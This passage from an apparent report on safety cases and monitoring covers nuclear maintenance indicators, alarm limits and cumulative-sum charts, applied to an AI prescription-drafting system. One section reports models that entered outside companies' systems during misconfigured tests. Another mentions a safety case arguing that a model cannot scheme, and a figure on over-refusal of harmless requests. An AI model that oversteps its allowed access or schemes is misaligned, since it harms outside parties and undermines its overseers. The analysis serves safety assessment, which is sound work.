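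The rule also has a loophole. A plant may decide to run unimportant equipment until it fails, and such failures then do not count as preventable. A plant can sometimes make this decision after a failure, so that the failure no longer counts as preventable. When one operator asked the NRC about this, the staff replied that it might be acceptable if the plant could show that further failures would have little or no effect on safety.

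Another operator described equipment of low safety significance that had failed because of a design problem. The plant decided that the equipment could be run to failure. It failed several more times and exceeded the plant's limit on functional failures of all kinds, but the plant counted none of these failures as preventable, so the equipment stayed in (a)(2). Management later decided to fix the design. The NRC staff answered that a run-to-failure policy needs a sound technical justification, because any equipment under the rule has some importance for safety.

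One way to reduce the temptation is to attach no penalty to the label. The NRC refuses to measure a plant's performance by the number of systems in (a)(1), because it fears this would discourage plants from moving equipment there. That helps but cannot be enough, since plants were reluctant to admit preventable failures even though these were not violations.

Keeping a record of all failures gives better protection. In the second operator's case, that record revealed the problem while the count of preventable failures stayed at zero. If the pharmacy chain's reviewers persuade themselves that three of its four preventable errors were unavoidable, the chain's upkeep will look better, but the total will still be six. The objection is therefore strong against a safety case that relies on preventable failures alone, but much weaker against one that uses them as a second record alongside the record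 of all failures.

The chain can make failures even harder to excuse by listing the expected measures in advance and counting doubtful cases as preventable. It should also limit how often the same excuse can be used. The misread abbreviation in the table was unforeseeable the first time, but if it causes another wrong dose after the chain has had time to add a check, that error is preventable.

### The misconfigured tests of 2026

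In 2026, models developed by Anthropic and Meta entered outside companies' systems during tests that people had misconfigured. Reviewers could attribute such an event to the model, the test set-up or a contractor, but to judge whether it was preventable, they need to identify who could have prevented it and what measure would have done so.

| Explanation | Party | Measure that reviewers could expect |
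|---|---|---|
| The test set-up was wrong | The developer | Confirm before the test that the model cannot reach outside systems |
| A contractor made a mistake | The contractor | Build the test environment as specified and check it |
| The model should have stopped | The developer | Train the model to stop if a target might be real, and have someone ready to halt the test |

The model is not a party in this sense, because people were responsible for the measures that might have prevented the failure. Reviewers can still say that the model failed. Which failure they record depends on the information the model had. If its instructions implied that every system it could reach was part of the test, it might have entered a real company's system while following them. In that case the barrier around the test failed, but a claim that the model follows its instructions could still be true. If the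 model continued despite clear signs that the target was real, both the barrier and the model failed.

Nuclear practice suggests that a developer cannot simply blame a contractor for a failure. The Maintenance Rule applies to equipment in a plant's switchyard, where the plant connects to the grid, no matter who maintains it. The NRC also counts acceptance and initial testing as maintenance, so a plant that puts faulty equipment into service may have had a chance to catch the fault. By the same reasoning, if a contractor left a route open to the internet and a simple check before the test would have revealed it, both the contractor and the developer could have prevented the failure. Reviewers should name both, even though the percentages of failures that each party could have prevented may then add up to more than 100%.

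Whether a failure was preventable also depends on what other developers had already reported. Before anyone had reported such a case, a developer might have argued that it could not have foreseen a model treating a real company as part of a test. Once one developer has published a case and others have had time to check their own set-ups, that argument no longer works for any of them. The risk estimate should include every entry into an outside company's system, whether it happened before or after the first published case.

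## Which measures can be followed over time

The pharmacy chain could plot dozens of monthly figures, from corrected doses to customer complaints, but only a few can show whether its safety case still holds. A measure is worth following for that purpose if it passes five tests.

1. **It estimates a named number in the safety case.** In the pharmacy, these are p (the probability of a wrong draft), m (the share of wrong drafts that pharmacists miss) and h (the share of missed ones that cause serious harm). If a figure moves and nobody can say which of these has changed, the chain cannot use it to revise its risk estimate.
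2. **It occurs often enough to show change.** If wrong drafts double from 20 to 40 a month, the chain can see it within a month. If serious harms double from 0.1 to 0.2 a month, the expected number over five years rises from 6 to 12, and even at the old rate there is a 2% chance of 12 or more.
3. **Its counting rule stays fixed.** Otherwise the chain has to rescore its old events whenever the rule or the grader changes.
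4. **Its exposure is known.** A count needs the number of requests, miles or demands behind it.
5. **People cannot easily improve it without improving safety.** Once managers reward a figure, staff may look for the cheapest way to move it.

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, used a similar list of criteria to choose performance indicators for reactors. According to its *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), the NRC looked for measures that were objective, valid and verifiable, sampled an area reasonably, allowed a risk-based threshold, and encouraged the right actions. It also wanted them to leave enough time to correct a problem before it became dangerous, which is a reason to look for precursors, the more frequent and less severe events on the path to harm.

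### Eight candidates

| Measure | What it estimates | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harms | The result of the whole risk model | Years can pass before a change shows |
| Precursors, such as wrong drafts | The frequency of an early step towards harm | The share that ends in harm can change |
| Safeguard misses | The probability that a check fails on demand | Logs contain the errors staff caught, not those they missed |
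| User complaints | A lower limit on failures, if reviewers confirm them | The number depends on how easy it is to complain |
| Disengagements of self-driving cars | How often the automation gives up or a human takes over | Drivers who intervene late improve the figure |
| Refusal rate | The share of all requests that a model declines | Refusals of harmless requests can outnumber the rest |
| Benchmark score | Performance on a fixed set of questions | Real use differs, and developers can train for the test |
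| Time to detect a failure | How long a fault goes on causing damage | Faults that nobody has found are missing from the average |

The safety case is about serious harms, so the pharmacy chain has to record every one, even though they are too rare to plot. Their total can also hide a shift in harm from one group to another, which *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) calls risk transfer. If the pharmacy's system halved the harm to adults and doubled the harm to children, the total could still fall. Some harms are never counted. A separate paper by Koopman and Widen (2024), on safety terminology, discusses robotaxis that got in the way of emergency crews in San Francisco, in some cases because the car had stopped to avoid the risk of a crash. Such stops can lower the crash rate and still delay an ambulance.

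The best measures for the pharmacy chain are the rate of wrong drafts and the rate at which pharmacists miss them. It needs both, because a rise in logged corrections could mean either that the AI system has got worse or that pharmacists have become more alert. The chain can follow the miss rate by repeating the seeding test each quarter with 200 wrong drafts. If the true miss rate were still 5%, the chance of pharmacists missing 20 or more of them would be less than 1%. The miss rate is weakest on the fifth test, because pharmacists who learn to recognise the seeded drafts will seem to have improved.

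User complaints fail most of the tests for a measure that can be followed over time. A developer that moves its complaint button into a submenu, for example, will receive fewer complaints about the same failures. Complaints are still worth reading because they reveal kinds of failure that nobody had thought to count, but they should not be plotted as a failure rate.

A disengagement happens when a self-driving car's automation switches off or a human driver takes over from it. Companies testing cars in California have had to report disengagements to the state, and miles per disengagement became a popular way of ranking them. Suppose a test fleet has 10 disengagements in 100,000 miles, and simulations show that 2 would have ended in a collision. The next year it has 5 disengagements in the same distance, and simulations show that 3 would have ended in a collision. Miles per disengagement has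 doubled from 10,000 to 20,000, with no sign that the car has become safer. A company can also raise the figure by choosing quieter roads, or by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which makes the tests more dangerous. Human takeovers disappear from the data once the car carries passengers with nobody at the wheel.

A safety case about misuse needs the share of harmful requests that the model answers. The overall refusal rate does not measure this, because its denominator includes harmless requests, which are not demands on the safeguard. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, and the model refuses 900 of them along with 5,000 harmless ones. After an update, for the same mix of requests, it refuses 800 harmful ones and 9,000 harmless ones. The overall refusal rate rises from 0.59% to 0.98%, which looks like greater caution, but the number of harmful requests the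 model answers doubles from 100 to 200.

Benchmarks do well on the third and fourth tests because their questions stay the same and the number of questions is known. However, they are too small to measure rare failures. At 2 wrong drafts per 100,000 requests, a benchmark of 1,000 prescriptions would produce an average of one failure every 50 runs. A benchmark score estimates p only if the questions match the mix of prescriptions in real use.

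Time to detect a failure belongs in a risk model, because a faulty update that produces 40 wrong drafts a day does twice as much damage in six days as in three. But the average detection time covers only the faults somebody found. If the chain catches two faults after one and three days, its average is two days. If an audit then finds a fault that started 100 days ago, the average rises to 35 days, so the chain would have looked better without the audit. Planting harmless faults and timing how long staff take to notice them avoids this problem.

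### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, requires companies to tie measures called safety performance indicators to their safety cases. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines such an indicator as a metric and a threshold attached to a claim in a safety case. The metric has to come from measurement, and if it doesn't meet the threshold, the claim is false.

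This definition rules out many commonly used measures. Passengers like smooth cornering, but a safety claim rarely depends on it. Even a camera's rate of missed detections is only a metric until the safety case specifies how many misses are acceptable, given the car's other sensors.

A breach matters even when nobody is hurt. Koopman (2021) divides the claim that a car avoids pedestrians into three smaller claims: the car detects pedestrians, steers around those it has detected, and stops if it cannot. If a fleet fails to detect pedestrians more often than its safety case allows, the detection claim is false, even if every undetected pedestrian steps back before being hit. The engineers then have to fix the car or the safety case.

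The strict logic has to allow for chance. Koopman and Kane point out that if the safety case budgets for one incident of some kind per 100 million kilometres, a single incident may be the one in the budget, and only the whole fleet's history can show whether there are too many. Likewise, if the pharmacists miss 11 of 200 seeded errors, the observed 5.5% does not refute a claim of 5%. The threshold for the count has to be higher than the number the claim predicts, by a margin the chain can calculate in advance.

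A claim can also be false while its indicator stays within the threshold, because the indicator catches only some of the ways the claim can fail (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, 2024). UL 4600 therefore requires companies to supplement lagging indicators, such as crashes, with leading ones, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe. The standard also highly recommends comparing what the leading indicators predicted with what later happened and recalibrating them.

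Ratiu and colleagues propose a second layer of monitoring, which they call meta-SPIs. One meta-SPI registers any loss that occurs while every lower-level indicator is within its threshold. For example, if a patient receives the wrong drug while the rates of wrong doses and of errors missed by pharmacists are both within their thresholds, the indicators did not cover one of the paths to harm. Another meta-SPI can reveal such a gap before a loss, because it registers any breach of a higher-level indicator while the lower-level ones are all within their thresholds. The proposal comes from an analysis of the argument behind the indicators and includes no field data on how many gaps such monitors would find.

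Engineers can choose indicators by starting from the risk model. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, do this for an aircraft that taxis autonomously. They derive the indicators from the risk assessment in the safety case, then use the measurements to revise that assessment. An indicator chosen this way automatically passes the first test.

In a safety case for its frontier model Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm through scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend) because it lacked the necessary combination of stealth and awareness of its own situation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that developers are working to improve some of the underlying abilities because they make a model more useful. It concludes that the safety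 case should explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it. One such threshold would be a limit on the model's score in a stealth test, although that score would come from testing rather than operation.

### How the nuclear index weights failures

An operator with several indicators has to decide how much each one matters. For reactors, the NRC uses the Mitigating Systems Performance Index to do this. Mitigating systems, such as emergency generators and cooling pumps, keep a fault from damaging the reactor core. The NRC's older indicators tracked how often these systems were out of service and applied the same threshold to each, regardless of how much the plant's risk depended on it. Dube, Atwood and colleagues (2005) report in *Independent Verification of the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) Results* that the older indicators could also count one fault twice if a failed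 support system disabled another system. The NRC tested the new index for 12 months on 20 reactors before adopting it.

The NRC training module *Mitigating System Performance Index (MSPI)* explains how the index combines unavailability and unreliability, both measured over the previous 12 quarters. Unavailability is the share of the reactor's operating hours in which equipment was out of service for maintenance or testing. Unreliability is the probability that the equipment would fail when called on. Engineers compare each with an industry baseline and multiply the difference by a weight from the plant's own risk model.

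The weight, known as Birnbaum importance, is the difference between the core-damage frequency if the equipment were certain to fail and the frequency if it were certain to work. In the risk model, the core-damage frequency F is close to a straight-line function of the failure probability q of any single piece of equipment:

F = a + B × q

Here a is the frequency from accidents that do not depend on this equipment, and B is the weight. If q rises by one percentage point, F rises by 0.01 × B. Risk software often reports s, the share of core-damage frequency that involves the equipment's failure. Since s = Bq/F, B = sF/q.

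Take an emergency generator, with invented numbers. The plant's core-damage frequency is 2 in 100,000 per year, 5% of it involves the generator's failure, and the generator fails on 2% of demands. Then

B = 0.05 × 0.00002 / 0.02 = 0.00005 per year

Suppose the reactor ran for 25,000 hours in three years and the generator was out of service for 400 of them, or 1.6%, compared with a baseline of 1%. Suppose also that several failed starts raised the generator's estimated unreliability from the 2% baseline to 4%. The NRC makes this estimate by combining the plant's few failures with a prior from industry experience. For simplicity, this example gives unavailability and unreliability the same weight, 0.00005. The extra unavailability contributes 0.00005 × 0.006, or 0.3 in a million per year, and the extra unreliability contributes 0.00005 × 0.02, or 1 in a million. The index is the sum, 1.3 in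 a million per year.

The NRC rates the result green up to 1 in a million, white up to 10 in a million, yellow up to 100 in a million, and red above that. The generator's system would be white, which may bring closer oversight. The yellow threshold comes from the NRC's guidelines on plant changes, under which an increase in core-damage frequency of more than 10 in a million per year is unacceptable. The NRC reasoned that uncorrected poor performance amounts to a permanent change.

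Two adjustments deal with extreme weights. One unlucky failure of very important equipment could push the index over the limit, so the NRC caps the contribution of the most significant failure at 0.5 in a million. Even many failures of unimportant equipment would hardly change the index, so joint guidance from the NRC and the Nuclear Energy Institute also sets a maximum number of failures. A system that exceeds this maximum turns white whatever its index.

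Adding unavailability and unreliability makes the index harder to game. A plant that skips maintenance keeps its generator in service for more hours, which lowers unavailability, but the generator will probably fail more often, which raises unreliability. The counting rules are also written down in detail. The NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance* describes a process for settling disputed interpretations, and each new edition of the rules incorporates the answers. The latest edition applies to data from January 2025.

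The index covers only part of the risk. In its draft *Mitigating System Performance Index* (2002), the NRC left inspectors to assess common-cause failures, multiple simultaneous failures, and conditions that normal tests could not reveal. Engineers also cannot apply the index unchanged to every reactor design. In *Mitigating Systems Performance Indicators for New Reactor* (2016), the NRC concluded that the index would need a different scope and formula for the AP1000, which relies on passive safety systems.

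The colours are also better for finding outliers than for following a trend. The NRC set the green band for its first set of indicators so that about 95% of plants would fall inside it. Nuclear Engineering International reports that 90 of 95 reactors were in the top performance category in the agency's ratings for 2025. An index could triple from 0.3 to 0.9 in a million and stay green, so operators who want early warning have to track the value itself.

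### An index for the pharmacy

The chain can build the same kind of index from its risk model, with serious harms per month in place of core damage. Wrong drafts are the initiating events, and the pharmacist's check is the mitigating system. The check's unreliability is the share of wrong drafts that pharmacists miss. Its unavailability is the share of drafts that leave the shop unchecked, perhaps because a busy pharmacist approves a batch unread.

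The safety case assumes 20 wrong drafts and 0.1 serious harms a month, so each extra wrong draft adds 0.005 expected harms. Raising the miss rate from 5% to 6%, with the same mix of errors, increases expected harm by a fifth, or 0.02 a month. Without checking, the 10 gross errors and 10 subtle ones in the earlier split would all reach patients, where they cause serious harm 55% and 5% of the time. That would mean 5.5 + 0.5 = 6 serious harms a month, compared with 0.1 under full checking, so each percentage point of unchecked drafts adds 0.059.

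| Quantity | Safety case | Observed | Weight | Extra harms per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts per million requests | 20 | 24 | 0.005 per draft | 0.020 |
| Share missed when checked | 5% | 7% | 0.020 per point | 0.040 |
| Drafts that nobody checked | 0% | 1% | 0.059 per point | 0.059 |
| Index | | | | 0.119 |

The index is 0.119, so expected harm has more than doubled. Half of the increase comes from the 1% of drafts that nobody checked, which a manager might have dismissed as the smallest change in the raw figures. Recalculating the whole risk model gives an increase of 0.138, because the effects of the three changes multiply and the index only adds them. The gap grows with the size of the changes. If wrong drafts and the miss rate both doubled, the index would be 0.2 extra harms a month, but the true increase would be 0.3.

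### Whether precursors predict harm

Any index of this kind depends on the weights staying the same. If one in ten uncaught wrong doses causes serious harm, the chain can track uncaught wrong doses and multiply by 0.1 to estimate cases of serious harm. This works as long as the mix of errors, the later safeguards and the patients stay much the same.

A small change in the mix of errors can invalidate the ratio. Suppose pharmacists tire and start missing 3% of gross errors instead of 1%, while still missing 9% of subtle ones. Wrong doses reaching patients rise from 1.0 to 1.2 a month, which would take years to notice, but expected serious harms more than double, from 0.1 to 0.21. The chain would do better to track gross and subtle errors separately, each with its own ratio.

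The ratio can also fail when staff focus on reducing the precursor itself. Suppose pharmacists' miss rates stay at 1% and 9%, and the chain adds an automatic check that catches every subtle error but no gross ones. Wrong doses reaching patients would fall by 90%, from 1.0 to 0.1 a month, but expected serious harms would fall by only 45%, from 0.1 to 0.055.

In Waymo's record so far, injury crashes have been a poor guide to serious ones when the ratio between them comes from human drivers. At human rates, Waymo's cars would have had 1,024 injury crashes by June 2026, and 58 of them, or about one in 18, would have caused serious injury or death. Applying that ratio to the 183 injury crashes the cars actually had predicts about 10 serious ones. Waymo recorded 3, though the count could rise as police reports arrive. If the human ratio applied, the chance of so few would be less than 1%. One possible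 reason for the difference is that other vehicles often run into a robotaxi that is standing still. The method made Waymo's cars look more dangerous than they were, but it would underestimate the danger of a system that has few minor crashes and an occasional terrible one.

Medicine has a similar pattern. Bates and colleagues measured the share of all drug injuries that were preventable. Applying that share to the serious injuries alone would have predicted only two-thirds of the actual number of preventable ones. Neither comparison follows one system over time, so neither shows how stable a ratio is after an operator estimates it from its own record.

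Nuclear regulators have the longest series. The NRC counts "accident sequence precursors", events such as a loss of outside power or a degraded safety system that bring a reactor closer to core damage. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) reports that their yearly number fell by about 60% over 25 years, under criteria that stayed fairly constant. Emergency shutdowns have been about half as frequent since 2020 as they were from 2000 to 2004, despite a slight recent rise. Inspection findings above the lowest level of significance fell by about 70%, but this is weaker evidence because part of the decline came from revised thresholds and much of it from modifications that made the same equipment failure less dangerous.

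No US reactor suffered core damage in those years, so nobody can check whether the risk of core damage fell along with the number of precursors. When the NRC first tested its indicators, it had to compare them with its earlier ratings of 17 plants. The indicators generally distinguished poor plants from superior ones but were less effective at identifying average plants. The agency also expects a few significant events to occur with little or no warning from any indicator.

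The NRC nevertheless relied partly on the precursor trend when it voted on 25 March 2026 for a leaner programme. Together with other changes, this cuts routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Precursors had declined while inspectors spent roughly 2,000 hours a year at a typical site. Some precursors are degraded conditions that someone has to find, so a further fall after the cut could reflect safer reactors or less inspection. To tell which, the NRC will have to track how each precursor was found and how many hours were spent on inspection and testing.

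## Setting alarm limits from the safety case's own numbers

An alarm limit is a number of failures, fixed in advance, that triggers a review if reached within a given period. The pharmacy chain's safety case predicts an average of 20 wrong drafts and one wrong dose reaching a patient each month, but the monthly counts will vary even if both predictions are right. The chain needs limits high enough that chance alone rarely triggers a review, but low enough that a real deterioration usually does. US nuclear plants had to work out how to set such limits in 1996, after inspectors found that many existing limits had no connection to the plants' risk models.

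### The inspections of 1996

Plants set their own limits under the Maintenance Rule. Callan reported that many allowed every system the same number of preventable failures per operating cycle, however often the system had to work. If a plant allows two failures in a two-year cycle, a pump that has to start 200 times can fail on 1% of its demands. A pump that has to start only for quarterly tests has eight demands, so the same limit allows it to fail on 25% of them. If the risk model uses 1% for both, the second pump can fail 25 times as often as assumed and still be within its limit.

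EPRI reported that four of the first five inspections found potential violations in how plants monitored reliability. The Nuclear Energy Institute and some operators complained that inspectors were enforcing a new requirement. The NRC disagreed, and repeated in a letter of 22 October 1996 that limits needed a sound technical basis. *Lessons Learned From Maintenance Rule Baseline Inspections* (Wong, Talbot and colleagues, 1999) covers 68 inspections of operating plants up to July 1998. Most plants had considered their risk models when setting limits, but early inspections found some that could not justify departing from the models' assumptions.

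Operators feared that the NRC would make them count every demand on every standby component and estimate each component's probability of failure. EPRI's technical bulletin 96-11-01, from November 1996, argued that such estimates would be useless.

### Too few demands to estimate a probability

A component tested quarterly has eight test demands in two years, and other uses rarely bring the total above 20. If it fails once in 10 demands, the best estimate of its failure probability is 10%, but the 80% interval runs from 1% to 34%. That range is too wide for an engineer to tell whether the risk model's figure is roughly right.

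With one failure in 20 demands, the upper end of the interval is still about 30 times the lower end. An arithmetic error in the bulletin obscures how little the extra demands help. The bulletin divides the upper limit by the best estimate to show how far apart they are, but for 20 demands it uses the best estimates for 10.

| Failures in 20 demands | Best estimate | Upper end of 80% interval | Ratio in the bulletin | Correct ratio |
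|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.182 | 1.82 | 3.64 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.245 | 1.23 | 2.45 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.304 | 1.01 | 2.03 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.361 | 0.90 | 1.81 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.415 | 0.83 | 1.66 |

The bulletin's last two ratios are impossible because an upper limit cannot be lower than the best estimate. Its figures also make 20 demands look much more informative than 10, for which the ratio after one failure is 3.37. The correct ratio for 20 demands is 3.64, which is no better, because relative precision depends on the number of failures and there is only one in both cases. The correction therefore strengthens EPRI's argument.

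### How likely is this count if the model is right?

EPRI turned the question round. Instead of estimating the probability from the failures, it took the probability from the risk model and calculated how often each number of failures should occur. If a component fails on each demand with probability p, the binomial formula gives the probability of r failures in n demands:

P(r) = n! / (r! (n − r)!) × p^r × (1 − p)^(n − r)

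With p = 0.01 and 20 demands, there is an 81.8% chance of no failures, a 16.5% chance of one and a 1.6% chance of two. If the model is right, one failure is therefore unremarkable, but two would be surprising. EPRI recommended allowing one failure but not two, and found that this limit suits most equipment with a failure probability between 0.001 and 0.1. Plants would not have to count demands exactly, because the same limit works for any number up to about 20.

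This connects the limit to the risk model, but the bulletin calculates only the chance of a false alarm, not the limit's power, which is the chance of an alarm when the equipment has deteriorated. If the pump's failure probability doubled to 2%, the chance of two or more failures in 20 demands would be only 6%. Even if the failure probability rose tenfold to 10%, that chance would be 61%. When the NRC later tested its performance index for safety systems, it set out to define acceptable rates for both false positives and false negatives.

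EPRI also says that two failures are "very unlikely to be random events", but whether that is true depends on how many components are in good condition. Suppose a plant has 100 components, and five of them fail ten times as often as the model assumes. In one cycle, about 3 of the five bad components and 1.6 of the 95 good ones would reach the two-failure limit. About a third of the alarms would therefore be false, even though each good component has only a 1.7% chance of triggering one.

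The second bulletin, 97-3-01 (March 1997), covers equipment that runs continuously. It uses a Poisson distribution with an expected failure count of λT, where λ is the risk model's failure rate and T is the running time.

EPRI considers a false-alarm rate of 5% to 10% tolerable and derives its alarm limits from that range. The last column of the table below adds the probability of detecting a doubled failure rate.

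| Expected failures (λT) | Failures that trigger an alarm | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of an alarm if the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 4.9% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.5% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 9.0% | 26% |
| 1.3 | 4 | 4.3% | 26% |

Failure counts are whole numbers, so a plant can choose only certain false-alarm rates. With 0.1 failures expected, an alarm set at one failure has a false-alarm rate of 9.5%, and an alarm set at two has a rate of 0.5%. EPRI suggests raising the expected count by monitoring for longer or pooling the records of similar equipment. For a motor with 0.08 expected failures a year on standby, monitoring for four years instead of two would raise the expected count from 0.16 to 0.32. But a plant that waits four years may run a bad motor for most of that time.

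### Limits for the pharmacy

The chain can calculate its limits in the same way. If an average of one wrong dose a month reaches patients, an alarm set at four would go off by chance in about 2% of months. If the rate doubled to two, the alarm would go off in only 14% of months, so the chain would wait seven months on average for it. For wrong drafts, with 20 expected a month, an alarm set at 29 would go off by chance in about 3% of months. If wrong drafts doubled to 40, it would go off in 97% of months.

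| What the chain counts | Expected | Alarm at | False alarm | Alarm if the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts in a month | 20 | 29 | 3% | 97% |
| Seeded errors that pharmacists miss, out of 200 | 10 | 17 | 2% | 79% |
| Wrong doses reaching patients in a month | 1 | 4 | 2% | 14% |
| Wrong doses reaching patients in a year | 12 | 20 | 2% | 82% |
| Serious harms in a year | 1.2 | 4 | 3% | 22% |

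The chain should therefore put its main alarms on the early steps of the risk model, where failures are common. A year's count of wrong doses gives a fairly powerful test, but at the doubled rate about 24 wrong doses would reach patients in that time. By counting wrong drafts, the chain would probably detect a doubling of the system's errors within a month, after 40 wrong drafts, nearly all of which pharmacists would have corrected.

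The pharmacists' miss rate needs its own alarm, because if the pharmacists started to miss 10% of wrong drafts instead of 5%, twice as many wrong doses would reach patients while the number of wrong drafts stayed at 20. The quarterly test with 200 seeded errors measures this rate, and its alarm limit comes from the binomial formula. Only the weak alarm on harms could detect a rise in the chance that a missed error causes serious harm.

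The chain's log contains only the wrong drafts that pharmacists correct, and the safety case predicts 19 of these. An upper limit of 28 for the log performs almost as well, with 3% false alarms and 96% power. It also makes sense to set a lower limit, because a sharp fall in corrections may mean that pharmacists are missing more errors. If the safety case is right, the chance of 10 or fewer corrections is only about 2%, but 10 is the expected number if pharmacists have started to miss half of the 20 wrong drafts. A count that low should therefore prompt a check on how well pharmacists are catching and recording errors.

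There is a quick way to find how common a failure must be for a useful alarm. The square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about one half, whatever the average. To have 5% false alarms and 95% power against a rise by a factor k, the two average square roots must be at least 3.29 standard deviations apart (1.645 for each kind of error). The required expected count is therefore about

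μ = (3.29 / (2 × (√k − 1)))²

By this calculation, detecting a doubling of the failure rate requires 16 expected failures per period, and detecting a 50% rise requires 54. If the safety case predicts far fewer, the operator has to accept a longer period, a lower chance of detecting the increase, or more false alarms.

The limit also has to change with the number of requests. If the chain's requests rise from 1 million to 1.5 million a month, the safety case predicts 30 wrong drafts a month. With the old limit of 29, the alarm would go off in 60% of months even if the chain performed as predicted, so the limit should rise to 41.

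All these calculations assume independent failures. If some wrong drafts share a cause and the variance of the monthly counts is twice their average, a limit of 29 will give a false alarm in about 10% of months instead of 3%. The chain can count separate causes instead of wrong drafts against the limit, or use the same square-root correction as for intervals, which would raise the limit from 29 to about 33.

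### Many limits at once

The chain tests the limit every month, so even with a 3% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year from the wrong-draft count alone is 34%. A developer that tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour each month, with a limit for each at the same false-alarm rate, would have about seven false alarms a year. EPRI advises plants to keep the rate for each limit to 10% at most, and notes that 10 components at that rate would still produce one false alarm per cycle on average. Staff usually can't tell which alarms are false, so they spend time and money correcting equipment that isn't faulty.

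Raising the limits reduces false alarms but also reduces the power to detect a real increase, by an amount that depends on how common the failures are. To have at most one false alarm a year from 20 monthly measures, the chance for each has to be below 1 in 240, or about 0.4%. For wrong drafts, this raises the limit from 29 to 34 and cuts the power to detect a doubling from 97% to 85%. For wrong doses reaching patients, it raises the limit from four to five and cuts the power from 14% to 5%. An operator with many measures therefore does better to leave rare failures out of its monthly alarms and review each one individually.

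The maximum number of failures that supplements the NRC's performance index is a very loose limit. Over three years, it is

4.65 × expected failures + 4.2

so if one failure is expected, the limit is nine. The Poisson formula would already make five a less than 0.4% chance. The NRC explains that the limit comes from 2,388 estimates of equipment reliability at 20 reactors, and that it treats anything below five times the industry average as normal. It wanted at most a 1% chance of a false positive, and at most 5% of positives to be false. These requirements make an alarm very credible, but equipment that fails at five times the expected rate has only a 7% chance of reaching nine failures in three years. Even at ten times the expected rate, the chance is 67%.

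Such a limit suits a regulator that wants to single out the worst plants for extra attention. It can't test whether one plant's risk model is right, because a plant may differ from its own model by a factor of five and still count as normal. A safety case needs a limit derived from its own number. An operator's baseline risk matters too. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue that the current Maintenance Rule criteria are too strict for new reactors with low baseline risk and too lenient for old reactors with higher baseline risk.

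### Slow drift

Monthly limits are poor at detecting a small, lasting change. Suppose wrong drafts rise from 20 to 24 a month and stay there. With the limit at 34, the chain would wait 32 months on average for an alarm, because a typical month's count is well below the limit and each month is assessed without counting earlier ones.

A cumulative-sum chart carries the excess forward. Each month, the chain adds the new count to a running total and subtracts the expected count plus an allowance. If the total falls below zero, it goes back to zero. In symbols,

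S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + X_t − μ₀ − κ)

where X_t is the month's count, μ₀ the expected count and κ the allowance. The alarm goes off when S_t reaches a threshold h. The usual allowance is half the smallest rise worth detecting, as in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026), which applies the method to electricity demand. To detect a rise from 20 to 24, the chain would use an allowance of 2 and so subtract 22 each month.

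Suppose the next eight months bring 24, 26, 21, 27, 25, 28, 23 and 27 wrong drafts. None reaches even the lower limit of 29. The running total of the excess over 22 a month goes to 2, 6, 5, 10, 13, 19, 20 and 25, so it passes the alarm threshold, also 22, in the eighth month. By a standard approximation, this chart gives false alarms about as rarely as the monthly limit of 34, but detects the rise to 24 after roughly 11 months instead of 32.

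Data on escalator faults show the same advantage. In *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025), a cumulative-sum chart reached its alarm threshold by the 16th observation, even though it was set to give only one false alarm in about 3,000 observations. A chart that tested each observation separately raised no alarm, even when set to allow one false alarm in 50.

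The method helps much less when failures are rare, because adding up one or two events a month in a different way can't make the evidence much stronger. For wrong doses reaching patients, the chain could subtract 1.5 a month and set the threshold at 3. It would then have a false alarm about once in 53 months, the same as with a monthly limit of four, and would detect a doubled rate after 5.7 months on average instead of 7.

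Choosing the threshold involves a trade-off between false alarms and power, as choosing a monthly limit does. *KAISEN* (2026) applied cumulative-sum charts to clinical risk models in 48 test runs, each with an artificial shift. The lowest threshold detected 41 of the shifts but produced 59 false alarms. Doubling it cut the false alarms to 11, while detections fell only to 38 and the median delay rose from zero to two monitoring periods. Raising the threshold was worthwhile here, and theory suggests that it often will be. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) states the classical result that the detection delay grows at most in proportion to the threshold, while the time between false alarms typically grows exponentially.

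The chain should keep the expected count in the formula at 20, the figure from the safety case. If it used the average of recent months instead, the baseline would rise along with the failures, and a slow enough deterioration might never set off the alarm.

### Quiet periods

A month in which no wrong dose reaches a patient is weak evidence for the safety case, since 14% of months would have none even if the rate had doubled from one a month to two. A clean record is even weaker evidence when failures are rarer. A component with 0.1 expected failures per cycle has a 90% chance of a cycle without failures, and one that is ten times worse still has a 37% chance. EPRI calculates that after a year without failures, a plant can claim with 90% confidence only that the rate is below 2.3 failures a year, while the plant's risk model probably assumes between 0.01 and 0.5.

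The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence, because a month without an alarm may still have had one, two or three wrong doses. If the rate had doubled, the chain would have a 40% chance of going six months without reaching four wrong doses in any month. For the wrong-draft alarm, however, six months without an alarm would be strong evidence against a doubling. A manager who reports that "no limits have been exceeded" should therefore also report the power of each limit.

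The total on a cumulative-sum chart never falls below zero, so quiet periods can't offset later failures. Without that rule, a year with 10 wrong drafts a month would take the total from zero to −144, and the chain could then have 40 a month for eight months before the total rose above zero.

### What an alarm should trigger

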